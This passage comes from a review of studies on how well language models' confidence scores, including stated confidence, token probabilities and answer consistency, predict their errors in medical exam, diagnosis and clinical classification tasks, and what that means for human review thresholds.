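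The simulation method did better when the right diagnosis was missing from the list. Sharma and colleagues gave four of the models complaints such as migraine and stomach trouble, which fitted none of the six diagnoses in the symptom set. Ideally, a model would spread the probability evenly across all six, which gives an entropy of 2.58 bits. The simulation method reached about 2.5 bits with every model. Token probabilities reached 1.0 to 2.1 bits and stated confidence 0.7 to 1.2, so both gave more probability to some wrong diagnoses than to others. When complaints fitted none of the three mouth conditions, the simulation method came close to the maximum of 1.58 bits with three models but reached only 0.9 with Med42.

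### Nine models on thirteen biomedical datasets

*A Study of Calibration as a Measurement of Trustworthiness* (2025) covers a wider range of tasks, not all of them clinical. It tested nine language models on the 13 datasets of BLURB, a collection of tests for biomedical text. The tasks include extracting the population, treatment, comparison and outcome from descriptions of studies, and identifying relations between things named in a text.

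A model may get such a task partly right, but ordinary ECE may count the whole answer as wrong. The study therefore introduced Flex-ECE, which gives partial credit. For example, if a model extracts three of four items correctly and reports a confidence of 0.80, the gap between confidence and outcome is 0.80 if the answer is counted as wrong, but 0.05 if it receives a credit of 0.75.

The average calibration error was 42.0 percentage points for stated confidence, 27.3 for sample consistency and 44.2 for a hybrid score. By task, the error ranged from 23.9 points for extracting the parts of a study to 46.6 for identifying relations. Medicine-Llama3-8B had the lowest average error of the nine models, at 29.8 points, but Flan-T5-XXL, a general model, ranked highest on 5 of the 13 datasets.

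Two standard corrections, fitted to a sample of checked answers, reduced the best average calibration errors to between 0.1 and 4.1 points. These results don't show whether the corrected scores predict which answers are wrong, because no version of ECE measures that.

### Referring counselling sessions for review

Referring uncertain cases to a human is more complicated when a system makes several decisions about one person, as practical systems often do. In *Conversational AI for Child Abuse Detection Through Multistage Counseling*, Moon, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained language models to read Korean counselling transcripts and decide whether a child had suffered neglect, emotional abuse, physical abuse or sexual abuse. The counsellor chooses either softmax probability or entropy to measure uncertainty. If any of the four decisions is too uncertain, the system refers the whole session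 to a human counsellor.

This rule is cautious but can create a lot of review work. If each decision had a 10% chance of being too uncertain, independently of the others, 34% of sessions would go to review. The decisions are probably related, which would lower the figure, but a threshold that looks strict for one type of abuse can still lead to many more reviews than expected.

The best model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, got all four labels right in 90.7% of the 321 test sessions, leaving about 30 sessions with at least one error. Labelling every session "no abuse" would get 53.3% right while missing every abused child, so overall accuracy is a weak guide to safety here. To catch every error, a clinic would have to review the most confident wrong session and every session ranked below it. If that session fell in the middle of the confidence ranking, the clinic would have to review half of all sessions,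 however well the score ranked the other wrong ones.

Some transcripts fall close to the border between "abuse" and "no abuse". Counsellors had scored each type of abuse from 0 to 10, and Moon and colleagues counted 5 or more as abuse, or 4 or more for neglect. One child who had suffered emotional abuse in the past but was now receiving care got a 4, so the label was "no abuse". A model that gives such a transcript a probability near 0.5 may be responding sensibly to the conversation, even though the reference label allows only yes or no.

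### Abstention and quotations in trial abstracts

A model can also decline to answer without giving a confidence score. In *Show Your Work*, Windisch, Weyrich and colleagues (2026) asked three commercial models whether each of 200 cancer trials admitted patients with localised disease, metastatic disease (cancer that has spread), both or neither. The models read only the titles and abstracts and could answer "unclear". Human annotators had consulted the full papers where necessary, so every trial had a definite reference label.

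| Model | Answered "unclear" | Macro-F1 on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 13.8% | 0.910 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2% | 0.933 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.8% | 0.828 |

GPT-5.2 answered "unclear" far more often than Gemini, yet its remaining answers were slightly worse. A model that often answers "unclear" is therefore not necessarily more reliable when it does give an answer. The comparison doesn't show that answering "unclear" was useless, because the models also differ in ability. Some of the "unclear" answers were reasonable, since the abstract didn't always contain the information in the reference label.

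That missing information also produced errors. The models' most common mistake was labelling trials as metastatic only when they admitted both groups of patients. One of the human annotators made the same mistake on seven trials whose abstracts mentioned only metastatic disease. Asking the models again would expose few such errors, because their labels changed little between runs. Agreement over three runs ranged from 0.83 to 0.97, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is chance, and Claude's was 0.91 despite its lower accuracy.

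Windisch and colleagues then required a word-for-word quotation from the abstract to support each label. Software checked that the quotation appeared in the abstract, and a language model given only the label and the quotation assessed whether it supported the label. The software check barely raised GPT-5.2's macro-F1, from 0.916 to 0.917, since a real quotation can still be irrelevant.

The check for support was more selective, and its benefit depended on the model that gave the answers. Keeping only supported answers raised Claude's macro-F1 from 0.777 to between 0.856 and 0.917, depending on which model was the judge, and left 67% to 74% of the answers that came with evidence. GPT-5.2's macro-F1 rose less, from 0.916 to between 0.924 and 0.947. For Gemini, the judges rejected 41% to 52% of the answers, but macro-F1 stayed about the same, between 0.932 and 0.951 compared with 0.945 before.

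A text classifier can also help evaluate another model's confidence scores. A hospital could use the classifier to estimate patients' prior risk from earlier notes, as Wang and colleagues did for chest X-rays, and then check the scores separately in the patients whose diagnosis is most in doubt.

### What depends on the model, the dataset and the labels

The calibration ranking of the ordinary scores changes from one dataset to the next. The table gives the average ECE from Sharma and colleagues, and its last column leaves out AlpaCare and Orca, the two models that did worst on the case reports.

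| Confidence score | Mouth conditions | Symptom descriptions | Case reports | Case reports, four models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.108 | 0.190 | 0.333 | 0.133 |
| Stated confidence | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.157 | 0.090 |
| Agreement across prompts | 0.085 | 0.185 | 0.213 | 0.128 |
| Sample consistency | 0.070 | 0.260 | 0.187 | 0.145 |
| Simulation method | 0.023 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.023 |

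Of the four ordinary scores, sample consistency was the best calibrated on the mouth conditions and the worst on the symptom descriptions. Stated confidence was the worst on the mouth conditions and the best on the other two sets. *A Study of Calibration as a Measurement of Trustworthiness* found a clear advantage for sample consistency over stated confidence, but these results show that it is not a general rule. The two studies used different prompts and kinds of answer, so a hospital needs to compare the scores on its own task.

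The choice of models matters as much. Leaving out two of the six models cuts the ECE of token probabilities on the case reports from 0.333 to 0.133, so most of the apparent disadvantage of token probabilities comes from models that nobody would use for this task. Size can't explain the difference, because all six models have 7 to 8 billion parameters. The studies offer little evidence on the effect of size. Henning and colleagues found large calibration errors in models with 70 billion parameters or more, but they tested them on news articles rather than clinical text. Compressing a model can also change its scores. When Sharma and colleagues reduced the precision of Mistral-7B's parameters to 4 bits, a common way to fit a model onto local hardware, the ECE of its token probabilities on the mouth conditions rose from 0.15 to 0.26, while the ECE of its stated confidence barely changed.

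Calibration and accuracy are repeatedly poor guides to whether a confidence score finds errors. On the case reports, stated confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities but worse at ranking correct answers above wrong ones. Sample consistency had the most accurate answers of the ordinary methods but the worst ranking. The simulation method was well calibrated on the mouth conditions but still gave high confidence to its answers for the cancers it missed.

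Rare labels make this harder to detect, because a classifier that never assigns a rare code can still look well calibrated on it. Monte Carlo dropout failed on code assignment, which suggests that an elaborate uncertainty method doesn't solve the problem either. A more direct test is to take the patients who have a rare diagnosis and count how many the classifier misses with confidence above the review threshold.

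## Whether stated confidence predicts errors on medical exam questions

Exam questions are convenient for testing stated confidence because they come with an answer key. Models released up to 2024 gave almost the same confidence scores to their wrong answers as to their right ones. Some newer models' scores separate right answers from wrong ones much better, but fewer studies cover these models and the results conflict.

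### Stated confidence against token probability

Bentegeac and colleagues used their one-reply prompt to ask nine models 2,522 US licensing questions from MedQA. They compared the confidence stated for each answer with the token probability of the chosen letter. The table gives the AUROC for telling correct answers from wrong ones.

| Model | Stated confidence | Token probability |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.51 | 0.71 |
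| Phi-3-Medium | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 |

Token probability predicted errors better than stated confidence did in every model. Stated confidence was nearly always above 80 and a multiple of 5, so many right and wrong answers had the same score. GPT-3.5 was the extreme case, with stated confidence above 98 for 95% of its correct answers and 91% of its wrong ones. Its token probabilities were also high, but they varied more and tended to be lower when the answer was wrong.

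For each model, Bentegeac and colleagues then found the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. The table shows what would happen if GPT-4o's answers below the threshold went to a person. The shares in the first two rows are calculated from the published rates.

| GPT-4o | Stated confidence | Token probability |
|---|---|---|
| Answers sent to a person | 38% | 28% |
| Errors among them, as a share of all errors | 74% | 87% |
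| Accuracy of the answers accepted | 95% | 98% |
| Accuracy of the answers sent on | 79% | 66% |

A reviewer using token probabilities reads fewer answers and finds more of the errors, though about two in three of the answers they read are still correct.

These figures slightly overstate performance, because the researchers chose each threshold on the same questions they used to test it. The token-probability threshold for GPT-4o also rounds to 100%, so a program that displayed whole percentages would show "100%" for many answers that pass and some that fail. The advantage of token probabilities also varies between question sets. On licensing questions from mainland China, their AUROC fell to 0.56 for Phi-3-Mini and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B.

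Bentegeac and colleagues conclude that doctors and patients should not rely on a chatbot's own confidence rating. They got similar results when they tried an expert role, a scale from 0 to 1, worked examples and a higher temperature. Their advice is sound for these nine models, but the experiment is less informative about models that reason first, because none of these variants had the model write out its reasoning before it answered.

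### Small gaps between right and wrong answers

Omar and colleagues took 655 licensing exam questions in five specialties and had GPT-4 reword each one twice, for a total of 1,965 questions. For each question, twelve models each divided 100 points of confidence among the four options. On average, the models gave their answer 76.1 points when it was right and 74.4 when it was wrong. The table shows five of the models.

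| Model | Accuracy | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.0% | 70.5 | 67.4 | 3.1 |
| GPT-4o | 73.8% | 64.4 | 59.0 | 5.4 |
| GPT-4 | 66.0% | 84.5 | 83.3 | 1.2 |
| Llama-3-70B | 63.4% | 59.5 | 53.6 | 5.9 |
| Qwen2-7B | 46.0% | 74.5 | 76.4 | −1.9 |

(The paper's abstract gives 5.4 as the largest gap, but its own results put Llama-3-70B at 5.9.)

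How well a 5-point gap separates right answers from wrong ones depends on how much the scores vary from one answer to the next. GPT-4o's scores had a standard deviation of 14 to 16 points, so the scores for right and wrong answers overlapped heavily. If they had varied by only 2 points, the same gap would have separated the two groups almost completely. If the scores follow a bell curve, the reported figures imply an AUROC of about 0.60. The study did not report an AUROC, and this estimate is rough, but it is in the same range as the other results for this generation of models.

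The paper's main finding is a negative correlation (−0.40) between confidence and accuracy across models, meaning that weaker models tended to be more confident. This correlation doesn't show whether a given model is less confident when it is wrong, which is what a hospital using one model needs to know. Qwen2-7B, for example, could be more confident than GPT-4o on average and still give its wrong answers lower scores than its right ones, although in fact it doesn't score its wrong answers lower.

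GPT-4o was underconfident by 11 points, with an average confidence of 63% and an accuracy of 74%. Both Claude models and Llama-3-70B were also underconfident, so the results don't show that the models were overconfident in general. The prompt may be part of the reason, since a model that has to divide 100 points among the answer options will usually give some to options other than its top choice.

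A statistically significant difference in confidence between correct and wrong answers can still be too small to identify most errors. *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure* (2025) tested four models on 237 questions from a nursing exam and counted scores of 8 or more as high confidence. GPT-4o gave high confidence scores to 165 of its 166 correct answers and 67 of its 71 wrong ones. The difference is statistically significant (P = .03), but rechecking every answer with a score below 8 would find 4 of the 71 errors. For Gemini 2.0 Pro, the same check would find 2 of 32 errors.

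*Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style questions* (2026) found slightly negative correlations, from −0.07 to −0.09, between confidence and correctness for ChatGPT-5, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5. The reported P values imply about 100 questions per model, so each correlation has a margin of error of about 0.2. The results rule out a strong link but are compatible with an AUROC of up to about 0.6.

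### Forty-eight models on one gastroenterology exam

In the broadest comparison, *Self-Reported Confidence of Large Language Models in Gastroenterology*, Naderi, Safavi-Naini and colleagues (2025) gave 48 models the 300 questions of an American College of Gastroenterology self-assessment exam and asked for a confidence score out of 10. The exam is behind a paywall, so the models are less likely to have been trained on it than on the public question sets.

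Average confidence ranged only from 8.0 to 9.6 across models, while accuracy ranged from 30% to 82%. The best AUROC was 0.626, for o1-mini, and several small models were below 0.5. With 300 questions, each AUROC has a margin of error of about 0.07, and the highest of 48 results is likely to be partly luck, so the ranking of the leading models means little. Still, none of them came close to the 0.87 that GPT-4o's token probabilities reached on MedQA.

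The models were also about as confident on hard questions as on easy ones, even though they made more errors on the hard ones. The study shows this for six models, the three with the best Brier scores and the three with the worst. It measured difficulty by the share of human test-takers who answered each question correctly, which was between 13% and 65% in the hardest quarter of the exam and at least 89% in the easiest quarter.

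The table compares four OpenAI models from the study across generations. The last column gives the Brier score each model would get if it always stated a confidence equal to its accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Brier score of a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 47.7% | 85.6% | 0.375 | 0.546 | 0.394 | 0.249 |
| GPT-4 | 66.5% | 90.2% | 0.237 | 0.605 | 0.278 | 0.223 |
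| GPT-4o | 74.0% | 88.6% | 0.148 | 0.604 | 0.208 | 0.192 |
| o1-preview | 81.6% | 91.5% | 0.100 | 0.576 | 0.157 | 0.150 |

The ECE fell by almost three quarters only because accuracy rose towards average confidence, which hardly moved. AUROC did not improve after GPT-4. Naderi and colleagues acknowledge that better calibration scores may reflect higher accuracy, and the results for these four models fit that explanation well.

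Naderi and colleagues compare the models' Brier scores with 0.25, the score of a model that always states 50% confidence, and report that five models did better. A stricter baseline is the score each model would get by always stating its overall accuracy, and all five did worse than that. By this measure, their confidence scores were less useful than their overall accuracy.

Some features of the test may have made the models look worse than they are. Of the 300 questions, 138 come with an image, such as an endoscopy picture, but the models received only the text. The missing images lower accuracy, although a well-calibrated model would also have lowered its confidence. The prompt told the models to act as experts, which the researchers suspect encouraged overconfidence. The researchers could not extract a confidence score from about 8% of the answers, partly because a length limit cut off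 some replies. According to the supplement to a later version of the paper, *Across Generations, Sizes, and Types, Large Language Models Poorly Report Self-Confidence*, one version of GPT-3.5 left out the score on 284 of the 300 questions, so a clinic couldn't use a review threshold with it.

### Differences between specialties

A model may be well calibrated in one specialty and overconfident in another. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) gave six models 100 MedMCQA questions in each of 20 specialties. The table shows averages across all 20 specialties.

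| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

Averaged over the six models, the ECE ranged from 0.041 for skin diseases, the specialty with the highest accuracy, to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, the specialty with the lowest. This pattern would be expected if the models' stated confidence varied little between specialties, because the gap between confidence and accuracy would then be widest where they made the most mistakes.

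With 100 questions per specialty, part of that range is chance. Even if all 20 specialties were equally hard, the best and worst would differ in average accuracy by about 5 percentage points if the six models made their mistakes independently, and by about 12 if they all missed the same questions. The real figure is probably in between, because models tend to miss the same hard questions and questions with faulty answer keys. Gemini 2.5's accuracy had a standard deviation of 3.3 points across specialties, and sampling alone would produce about 3. GPT-4o's was 6.5, nearly twice what chance would produce, so at least some of its differences between specialties are real. Boie and colleagues suggest that the answers in preventive medicine are more ambiguous, but they did not check the questions for difficulty or style.

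Small samples also inflate every ECE in the study, and averaging over specialties doesn't remove the inflation. A perfectly calibrated model could average an ECE of 0.05 on 100 questions, which is not far below the 0.060 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the 0.063 for GPT-5. The difference between the two models is negligible.

The study reports no AUROC, so it can't show whether confidence scores distinguish wrong answers from correct ones. A constant score of 91% can't distinguish them at all, yet it would have given GPT-5 an average ECE of about 0.034, roughly half that of its real scores. This estimate is based on how much GPT-5's accuracy varied between specialties.

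*Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2026) tested ten open-weight models on 1,810 questions from 11 specialties. It compared two scores based on token probabilities, stated confidence from a second request, and semantic entropy over ten sampled answers. Semantic entropy performed best overall, so it was the only score for which the paper measured discrimination by specialty and question type. The findings on specialties therefore can't be carried over to stated confidence.

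Even the better score worked unevenly across models and specialties. In paediatrics, DeepSeek-R1-70B was the most accurate model, answering 89% of questions correctly, but it was less well calibrated than Llama 3.1 70B, which answered 85% correctly. OpenBioLLM-70B, a model with extra medical training, did well in biomedical engineering but less well in cardiology and infectious diseases.

The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, had the highest AUROC, although it got only 51% of the questions right in obstetrics and gynaecology, for example. Its AUROC may be high because its errors are easier to detect, rather than because it is better at recognising its limits. A weak model fails on many questions because it lacks the relevant knowledge, and its sampled answers to them vary widely, which signals a likely error. As a stronger model gets those questions right, its remaining errors are mostly subtle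 ones or mistakes in the answer key, which are harder to detect. AUROC can therefore fall as a model improves.

On speech and language pathology, all ten models scored between 27% and 35%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, although DeepSeek-R1-70B scored 93% in clinical psychology. The answer key may contain errors, as it may for the questions that all twelve of Nananukul and Kejriwal's models missed.

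### Differences between types of question

Testoni and Calixto also sorted the questions into six types. Definitions were among the easiest, with accuracies from 65% to 87%. Procedures and operations were among the hardest, and only one model got more than 70% of them right. On the harder types, the models made more mistakes and semantic entropy was worse at separating those mistakes from correct answers, which makes it less useful to a reviewer there. OpenBioLLM-70B had the highest accuracy on procedures but the worst calibration and discrimination.

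The same study also tested whether the written reasoning of some models could help predict errors. The researchers measured the length of each reply and counted its self-directed questions and uses of "Wait". They fitted a linear formula to these measures on 40% of the questions and tested it on the rest. In the two reasoning models, the formula performed nearly as well as semantic entropy, using one reply per question instead of ten. This suggests that signs of hesitation in a model's reasoning can help predict errors even when its stated confidence doesn't. However, fitting the formula requires questions with known answers, and the researchers haven't yet had clinicians check which flagged answers need review.

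### Questions with no right answer

In 2025, Griot and colleagues built MetaMedQA to test whether a model recognises a question that has no answer, which an ordinary exam can't show. According to *Medmarks*, it adds unanswerable and fictional questions to MedQA items, along with two further answer options, "None of the above" and "I don't know or cannot answer".

Of the 1,373 questions, 277 have no correct answer among the four medical options. The correct answer is "None of the above" for 115 of these and "I don't know" for the other 162, which include 100 questions about an organ that does not exist. Griot and colleagues concluded that language models lack the awareness of their own knowledge (metacognition) that medical reasoning requires.

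Two later studies gave newer models the same test and also asked them to state their confidence. *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) tested GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-5.5. *Jev in Medicine* (Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho, 2026) tested GPT-6 Sol, which had to give a probability for each option. The GPT-6 Sol figures are for its medium reasoning setting.

| Measure | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Sol |
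|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 56.4% | 84.9% | 82.7% |
| Average stated confidence | 79.7% | 91.2% | 97.3% |
| ECE | 0.276 | 0.062 | 0.146 |
| AUROC for errors | 0.582 | 0.819 | 0.801 |
| "I don't know" when that was correct | 25.9% | 56.2% | 8.6% |

An AUROC of 0.8 is far higher than any in the gastroenterology study. Yet GPT-6 Sol was much worse than GPT-5.5 at declining to answer. It missed 148 of the 162 unanswerable questions, and these misses made up more than 60% of its 237 errors. On the remaining 1,211 questions, it was right 93% of the time, compared with 89% for GPT-5.5.

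The difference between the models may be due at least partly to their instructions. In the GPT-5.5 study, the model also had to state in every reply whether more information was needed, which may have prompted it to consider that a question had no answer. The request to GPT-6 Sol contained no such hint, and guessing is reasonable if a model treats the test as a normal exam. Separating the effect of the instructions from that of the model would require testing both models with the same instructions.

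GPT-6 Sol gave a probability of at least 0.9 to 93% of its answers, and 86% of those were correct. Three quarters of its errors were in this group. At least 91 of these 180 confident errors must have been on unanswerable questions, because the model made only 89 errors on answerable ones. Probabilities between 0.8 and 0.9 were even more misleading, since only 41% of those answers were correct.

Small differences near the top of the confidence scale held much of the useful information. When Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho kept only the most confident 53% of GPT-6 Sol's answers, 94% were correct. The result was about the same for Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI that assigns probabilities to a fixed list of options instead of writing text. TypeSafe AI trained Jev specifically for calibration, and on this test Jev's ECE (0.063) was much lower than GPT-6 Sol's and its AUROC (0.845) was higher.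 But Jev made more errors, and GPT-6 Sol had the lower risk over the whole risk–coverage curve. Jev's probabilities didn't help with the unanswerable questions either, since it chose "I don't know" for only 10.5% of them.

GPT-6 Sol's answers with a stated confidence above 0.9 were more reliable on specialist training exams than on MetaMedQA. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), almost all the model's answers to questions from these exams, all of which had an answer, met a confidence threshold of 0.90, and every one that did was correct. The stated probabilities of the smaller, locally run models in the same study were poor at separating right answers from wrong ones.

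### Larger models

Within a model family, the stated confidence of larger versions usually predicts errors modestly better. In the gastroenterology study, the AUROC of Llama 3.1's stated confidence was 0.51 with 8 billion parameters (no better than chance), 0.54 with 70 billion and 0.59 with 405 billion (still weak). On MedQA, going from 8 to 70 billion parameters raised the AUROC of Llama's stated confidence by only 0.02 but that of its token probabilities by 0.11. The larger model's token probabilities evidently contained information about its errors that its stated confidence did not reflect. The AUROC of Gemma 2's stated confidence, however, fell from 0.60 for the smaller version to 0.56 for the larger.

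Omar and colleagues found no consistent relation between model size and the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers, but Testoni and Calixto found that stated confidence was more reliable in larger models. In the GPT-5 family, the ECE rose from 0.063 for the full model to about 0.09 for the two smaller ones, but accuracy also fell, which would by itself widen the gap between confidence and accuracy.

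### Newer models: better calibrated or only more accurate?

For models up to 2024, higher accuracy explains most of the improvement in calibration. Comparing models of similar accuracy shows that calibration can also improve separately, and that developers differ in how well they have achieved this. GPT-5-nano got slightly fewer MedMCQA questions right than GPT-4o, which is more than a year older, but had a lower ECE (0.092 against 0.127). Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-mini had the same accuracy, but their ECEs were 0.060 and 0.091.

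Discrimination is a harder test, because a model can't improve it just by lowering all its confidence scores. On MetaMedQA, it was much higher for GPT-5.5 (0.82) than for GPT-4.1-nano (0.58). GPT-5.5's Brier score was 0.112, better than the 0.128 it would have received by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question. GPT-4.1-nano's was 0.318, worse than the 0.246 it would have received the same way. But GPT-4.1-nano is a very small model, so this comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of generation.

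Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, compared an older model with three newer ones on the same 94 multiple-choice quiz cases, each with ultrasound images. They asked every question 20 times, which let them compare the confidence stated in the first reply with sample consistency.

| Model | Accuracy of first reply | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, sample consistency |
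|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43.6% | 0.597 | 0.577 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.9% | 0.706 | 0.668 |
| GPT-5 | 67.0% | 0.719 | 0.740 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.5% | 0.532 | 0.790 |

Stated confidence predicted errors better for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 than for GPT-4o, but it was barely better than chance for Gemini 3 Pro, the most accurate of the four. Gemini's repeated answers predicted its errors much better. With only 94 cases, each AUROC has a margin of error of about 0.1, so the table doesn't establish that GPT-5 improved on GPT-4o, though the difference between Gemini's two scores is more convincing.

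Averaging the 20 stated scores raised Gemini's AUROC to 0.661 but lowered GPT-5's to 0.659 and Claude's to 0.636. Multiplying the share of replies that chose an option by their average confidence worked better, with an AUROC of 0.826 for Gemini and 0.767 for GPT-5. For example, if 12 of 20 replies choose A with an average confidence of 80% and 8 choose B with an average of 90%, A scores 48 and B scores 36. The method picks A, and its score reflects both the disagreement among replies and their stated doubt. This requires 20 replies per case.

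*Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (Nazzal, 2026) tested GPT models on distinguishing Alzheimer-type dementia from cognitive problems due to depression. Stated confidence predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.876 in the main test, but newer or stronger models did not necessarily do better. Outside medicine, *ConfidenceBench* tested 15 models on 200 questions. More reasoning and larger size generally improved calibration, but the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models did worse than a baseline of calibrated guessing.

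The exam results include two models released in 2026, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. The newest Claude and Gemini models in these exam and quiz studies are Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both from late 2025. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* (2026) describes a 200-case radiology test that included Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro. The test weights answers by confidence, and the best model scored 758 out of 2,000, compared with 989 for a panel of radiologists. Because the score combines accuracy and confidence, it doesn't show how well the models' confidence predicts their errors.

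Models are also starting to make too few errors on standard exams to test well whether confidence predicts them. In October 2026, Freyer, Glauert and colleagues reported in *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* that the best generative model answered 96.9% of the 1,273 MedQA test questions correctly. They did not ask the generative models for confidence, but if they had, that model's 40 errors would have been enough to measure the AUROC of its confidence scores only to within about 0.08.

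Harder exams would produce more errors, and models would be less likely to have memorised the answers to recent ones. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) uses the Spanish residency exam for this. It reports calibration and discrimination separately for older exams, which have been public for years, and for the 2025 exam, which candidates took after all four models in the study had been released.

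## Whether confidence predicts errors in diagnosis and treatment tasks

A multiple-choice exam question gives the model a short list of answers and, usually, all the facts needed to choose one, but a doctor often has neither. Researchers have tested confidence scores on tasks that remove one or both of these aids, sometimes using real patients' records. No type of score was consistently best, and most were only moderately good at separating right answers from wrong ones.

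### Written answers to patient scenarios

Removing the answer options is the smallest step away from an exam. An early comparison did this with 418 US medical licensing exam questions and added 200 case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 105 scenarios based on difficult hospital patients. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Llama 3 wrote a diagnosis or treatment for each, and physicians marked the answers.

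The researchers used a second request to ask the models how confident they were, calculated the average and lowest token probability in each answer, and measured how closely 15 repeated answers agreed. This agreement, called sample consistency, was usually best at distinguishing correct answers from errors. Its AUROC for errors ranged from 0.68 for Llama 3 to 0.79 for GPT-4 in diagnosis, and from 0.56 for Llama 2 to 0.75 for Llama 3 in treatment. However, stated confidence worked better for Llama 3's diagnoses, and token probability worked better for Llama 2's treatments. Stated confidence consistently overestimated accuracy.

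Calibration depended on the method of measuring agreement between answers. When GPT-4 counted how many of the 15 answers matched the most common one, the scores were fairly close to the models' accuracy. Scores from an embedding model were slightly better at ranking answers by how likely they were to be correct. But nearly all the embedding scores fell between 0.8 and 1.0, so a hospital would have to recalibrate them on checked cases before treating them as probabilities.

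The mix of cases may have raised the AUROCs for diagnosis. GPT-4 got 32% of the journal cases right, compared with 69% of the licensing questions and 62% of the hospital scenarios. A score could therefore rank many errors below correct answers just by being lower for journal cases. The treatment questions included no journal cases, which may be one reason the scores usually did worse on treatment. The models are also several generations old, and every scenario came with a finished description of the patient.

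### Misleading and ambiguous cases

Some patients resemble a textbook case but need a different response. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* tests models on such cases with 100 multiple-choice questions designed to trigger a familiar but wrong answer. In one, a patient takes a blood thinner, which suggests bleeding in the brain, but the patient has no brain. In 53 of the questions, one option is to seek more information. Five physicians averaged 66%, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 52%.

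Repeating the questions 15 times did not expose most of the errors. Even the best models gave consistent answers much more often than correct ones, and smaller models were even more overconfident. Of the 20 questions that most of the physicians missed, DeepSeek-R1 answered nine correctly in at least 11 of the 15 runs and eight incorrectly in at least 11.

The design of the test may have produced some of this agreement. The researchers set the temperature to 0 where they could and changed only the patient's age between runs, by up to ten days, which left little room for answers to differ. Ordinary sampling might have shown more uncertainty. The study did not measure stated confidence, and its questions are unlikely to come up in practice.

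In Nazzal's test on dementia and depression, errors clustered in one kind of case. In most conditions the model was always right and stated a confidence of 75% to 85%, so it was underconfident. When moderate signs of Alzheimer-type disease came with conflicting information, it was right in only 4 of 9 trials, but its average confidence was still 73%. Within those nine trials, confidence averaged 76% for right answers and 70% for wrong ones. The high AUROC for the whole test (0.876) may therefore come largely from the contrast between this condition and the easy ones.

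*When Confidence Fails* (2026) added increasingly strong cues of uncertainty to medical questions. GPT-5 was slightly underconfident, while Llama and Mistral were badly overconfident. Llama was right 75% of the time, and Mistral was right about 50% of the time with confidence close to 1. Accuracy barely changed as the cues became stronger, so the cues alone were no reason for confidence to fall, even where it was already too high. The paper nevertheless criticises models whose confidence barely changed.

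Confidence also hardly varied when models diagnosed skin conditions from patients' own photographs. In *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026), three models rated their confidence in their top diagnosis from 1 to 5. Their average ratings over 318 cases were between 4.1 and 4.2, with standard deviations of only 0.3 to 0.5. Ratings were similar for cases that a panel of dermatologists found easy and cases it found hard. A clinic that referred patients only when the model reported low confidence would therefore miss most of the hard cases. The photographs are close to what a clinic might receive, but how hard a case was for dermatologists is only an indirect guide to whether the models got it wrong.

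### The cost of repeating an image question

Han and colleagues tested models on multiple-choice ultrasound quizzes from a professional society's website, a task further from patient care. The models received the images with the patient's age, sex and main complaint or medical history. Users of the site, mostly radiologists and trainees, had a median accuracy of 59%.

The table shows the Brier scores from the corrected version of the paper. The combined score is sample consistency multiplied by average stated confidence. The last column shows the Brier score each model would get if it gave every answer the same confidence, equal to its accuracy.

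| Model | Stated confidence, first reply | Sample consistency | Combined score | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.459 | 0.435 | 0.368 | 0.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.339 | 0.321 | 0.259 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5 | 0.230 | 0.219 | 0.185 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.229 | 0.178 | 0.163 | 0.19–0.20 |

Stated confidence did worse than the constant for all four models. The combined score beat the constant for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but not for the other two. Some of its advantage over the other scores comes from arithmetic. It is the product of two numbers no greater than 1, so it can't be higher than either of them, and lower scores help when a model is overconfident. Han and colleagues devised the combined score on these 94 cases, so it still needs testing on others.

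About ten replies per case were enough for stable results. Ten replies from GPT-5 took an average of 16 minutes, compared with 71 seconds for one. Ten replies from GPT-4o took one minute. A few very slow replies inflated GPT-5's average. A hospital could save time by sending the requests in parallel, but it would still pay for ten times as many tokens.

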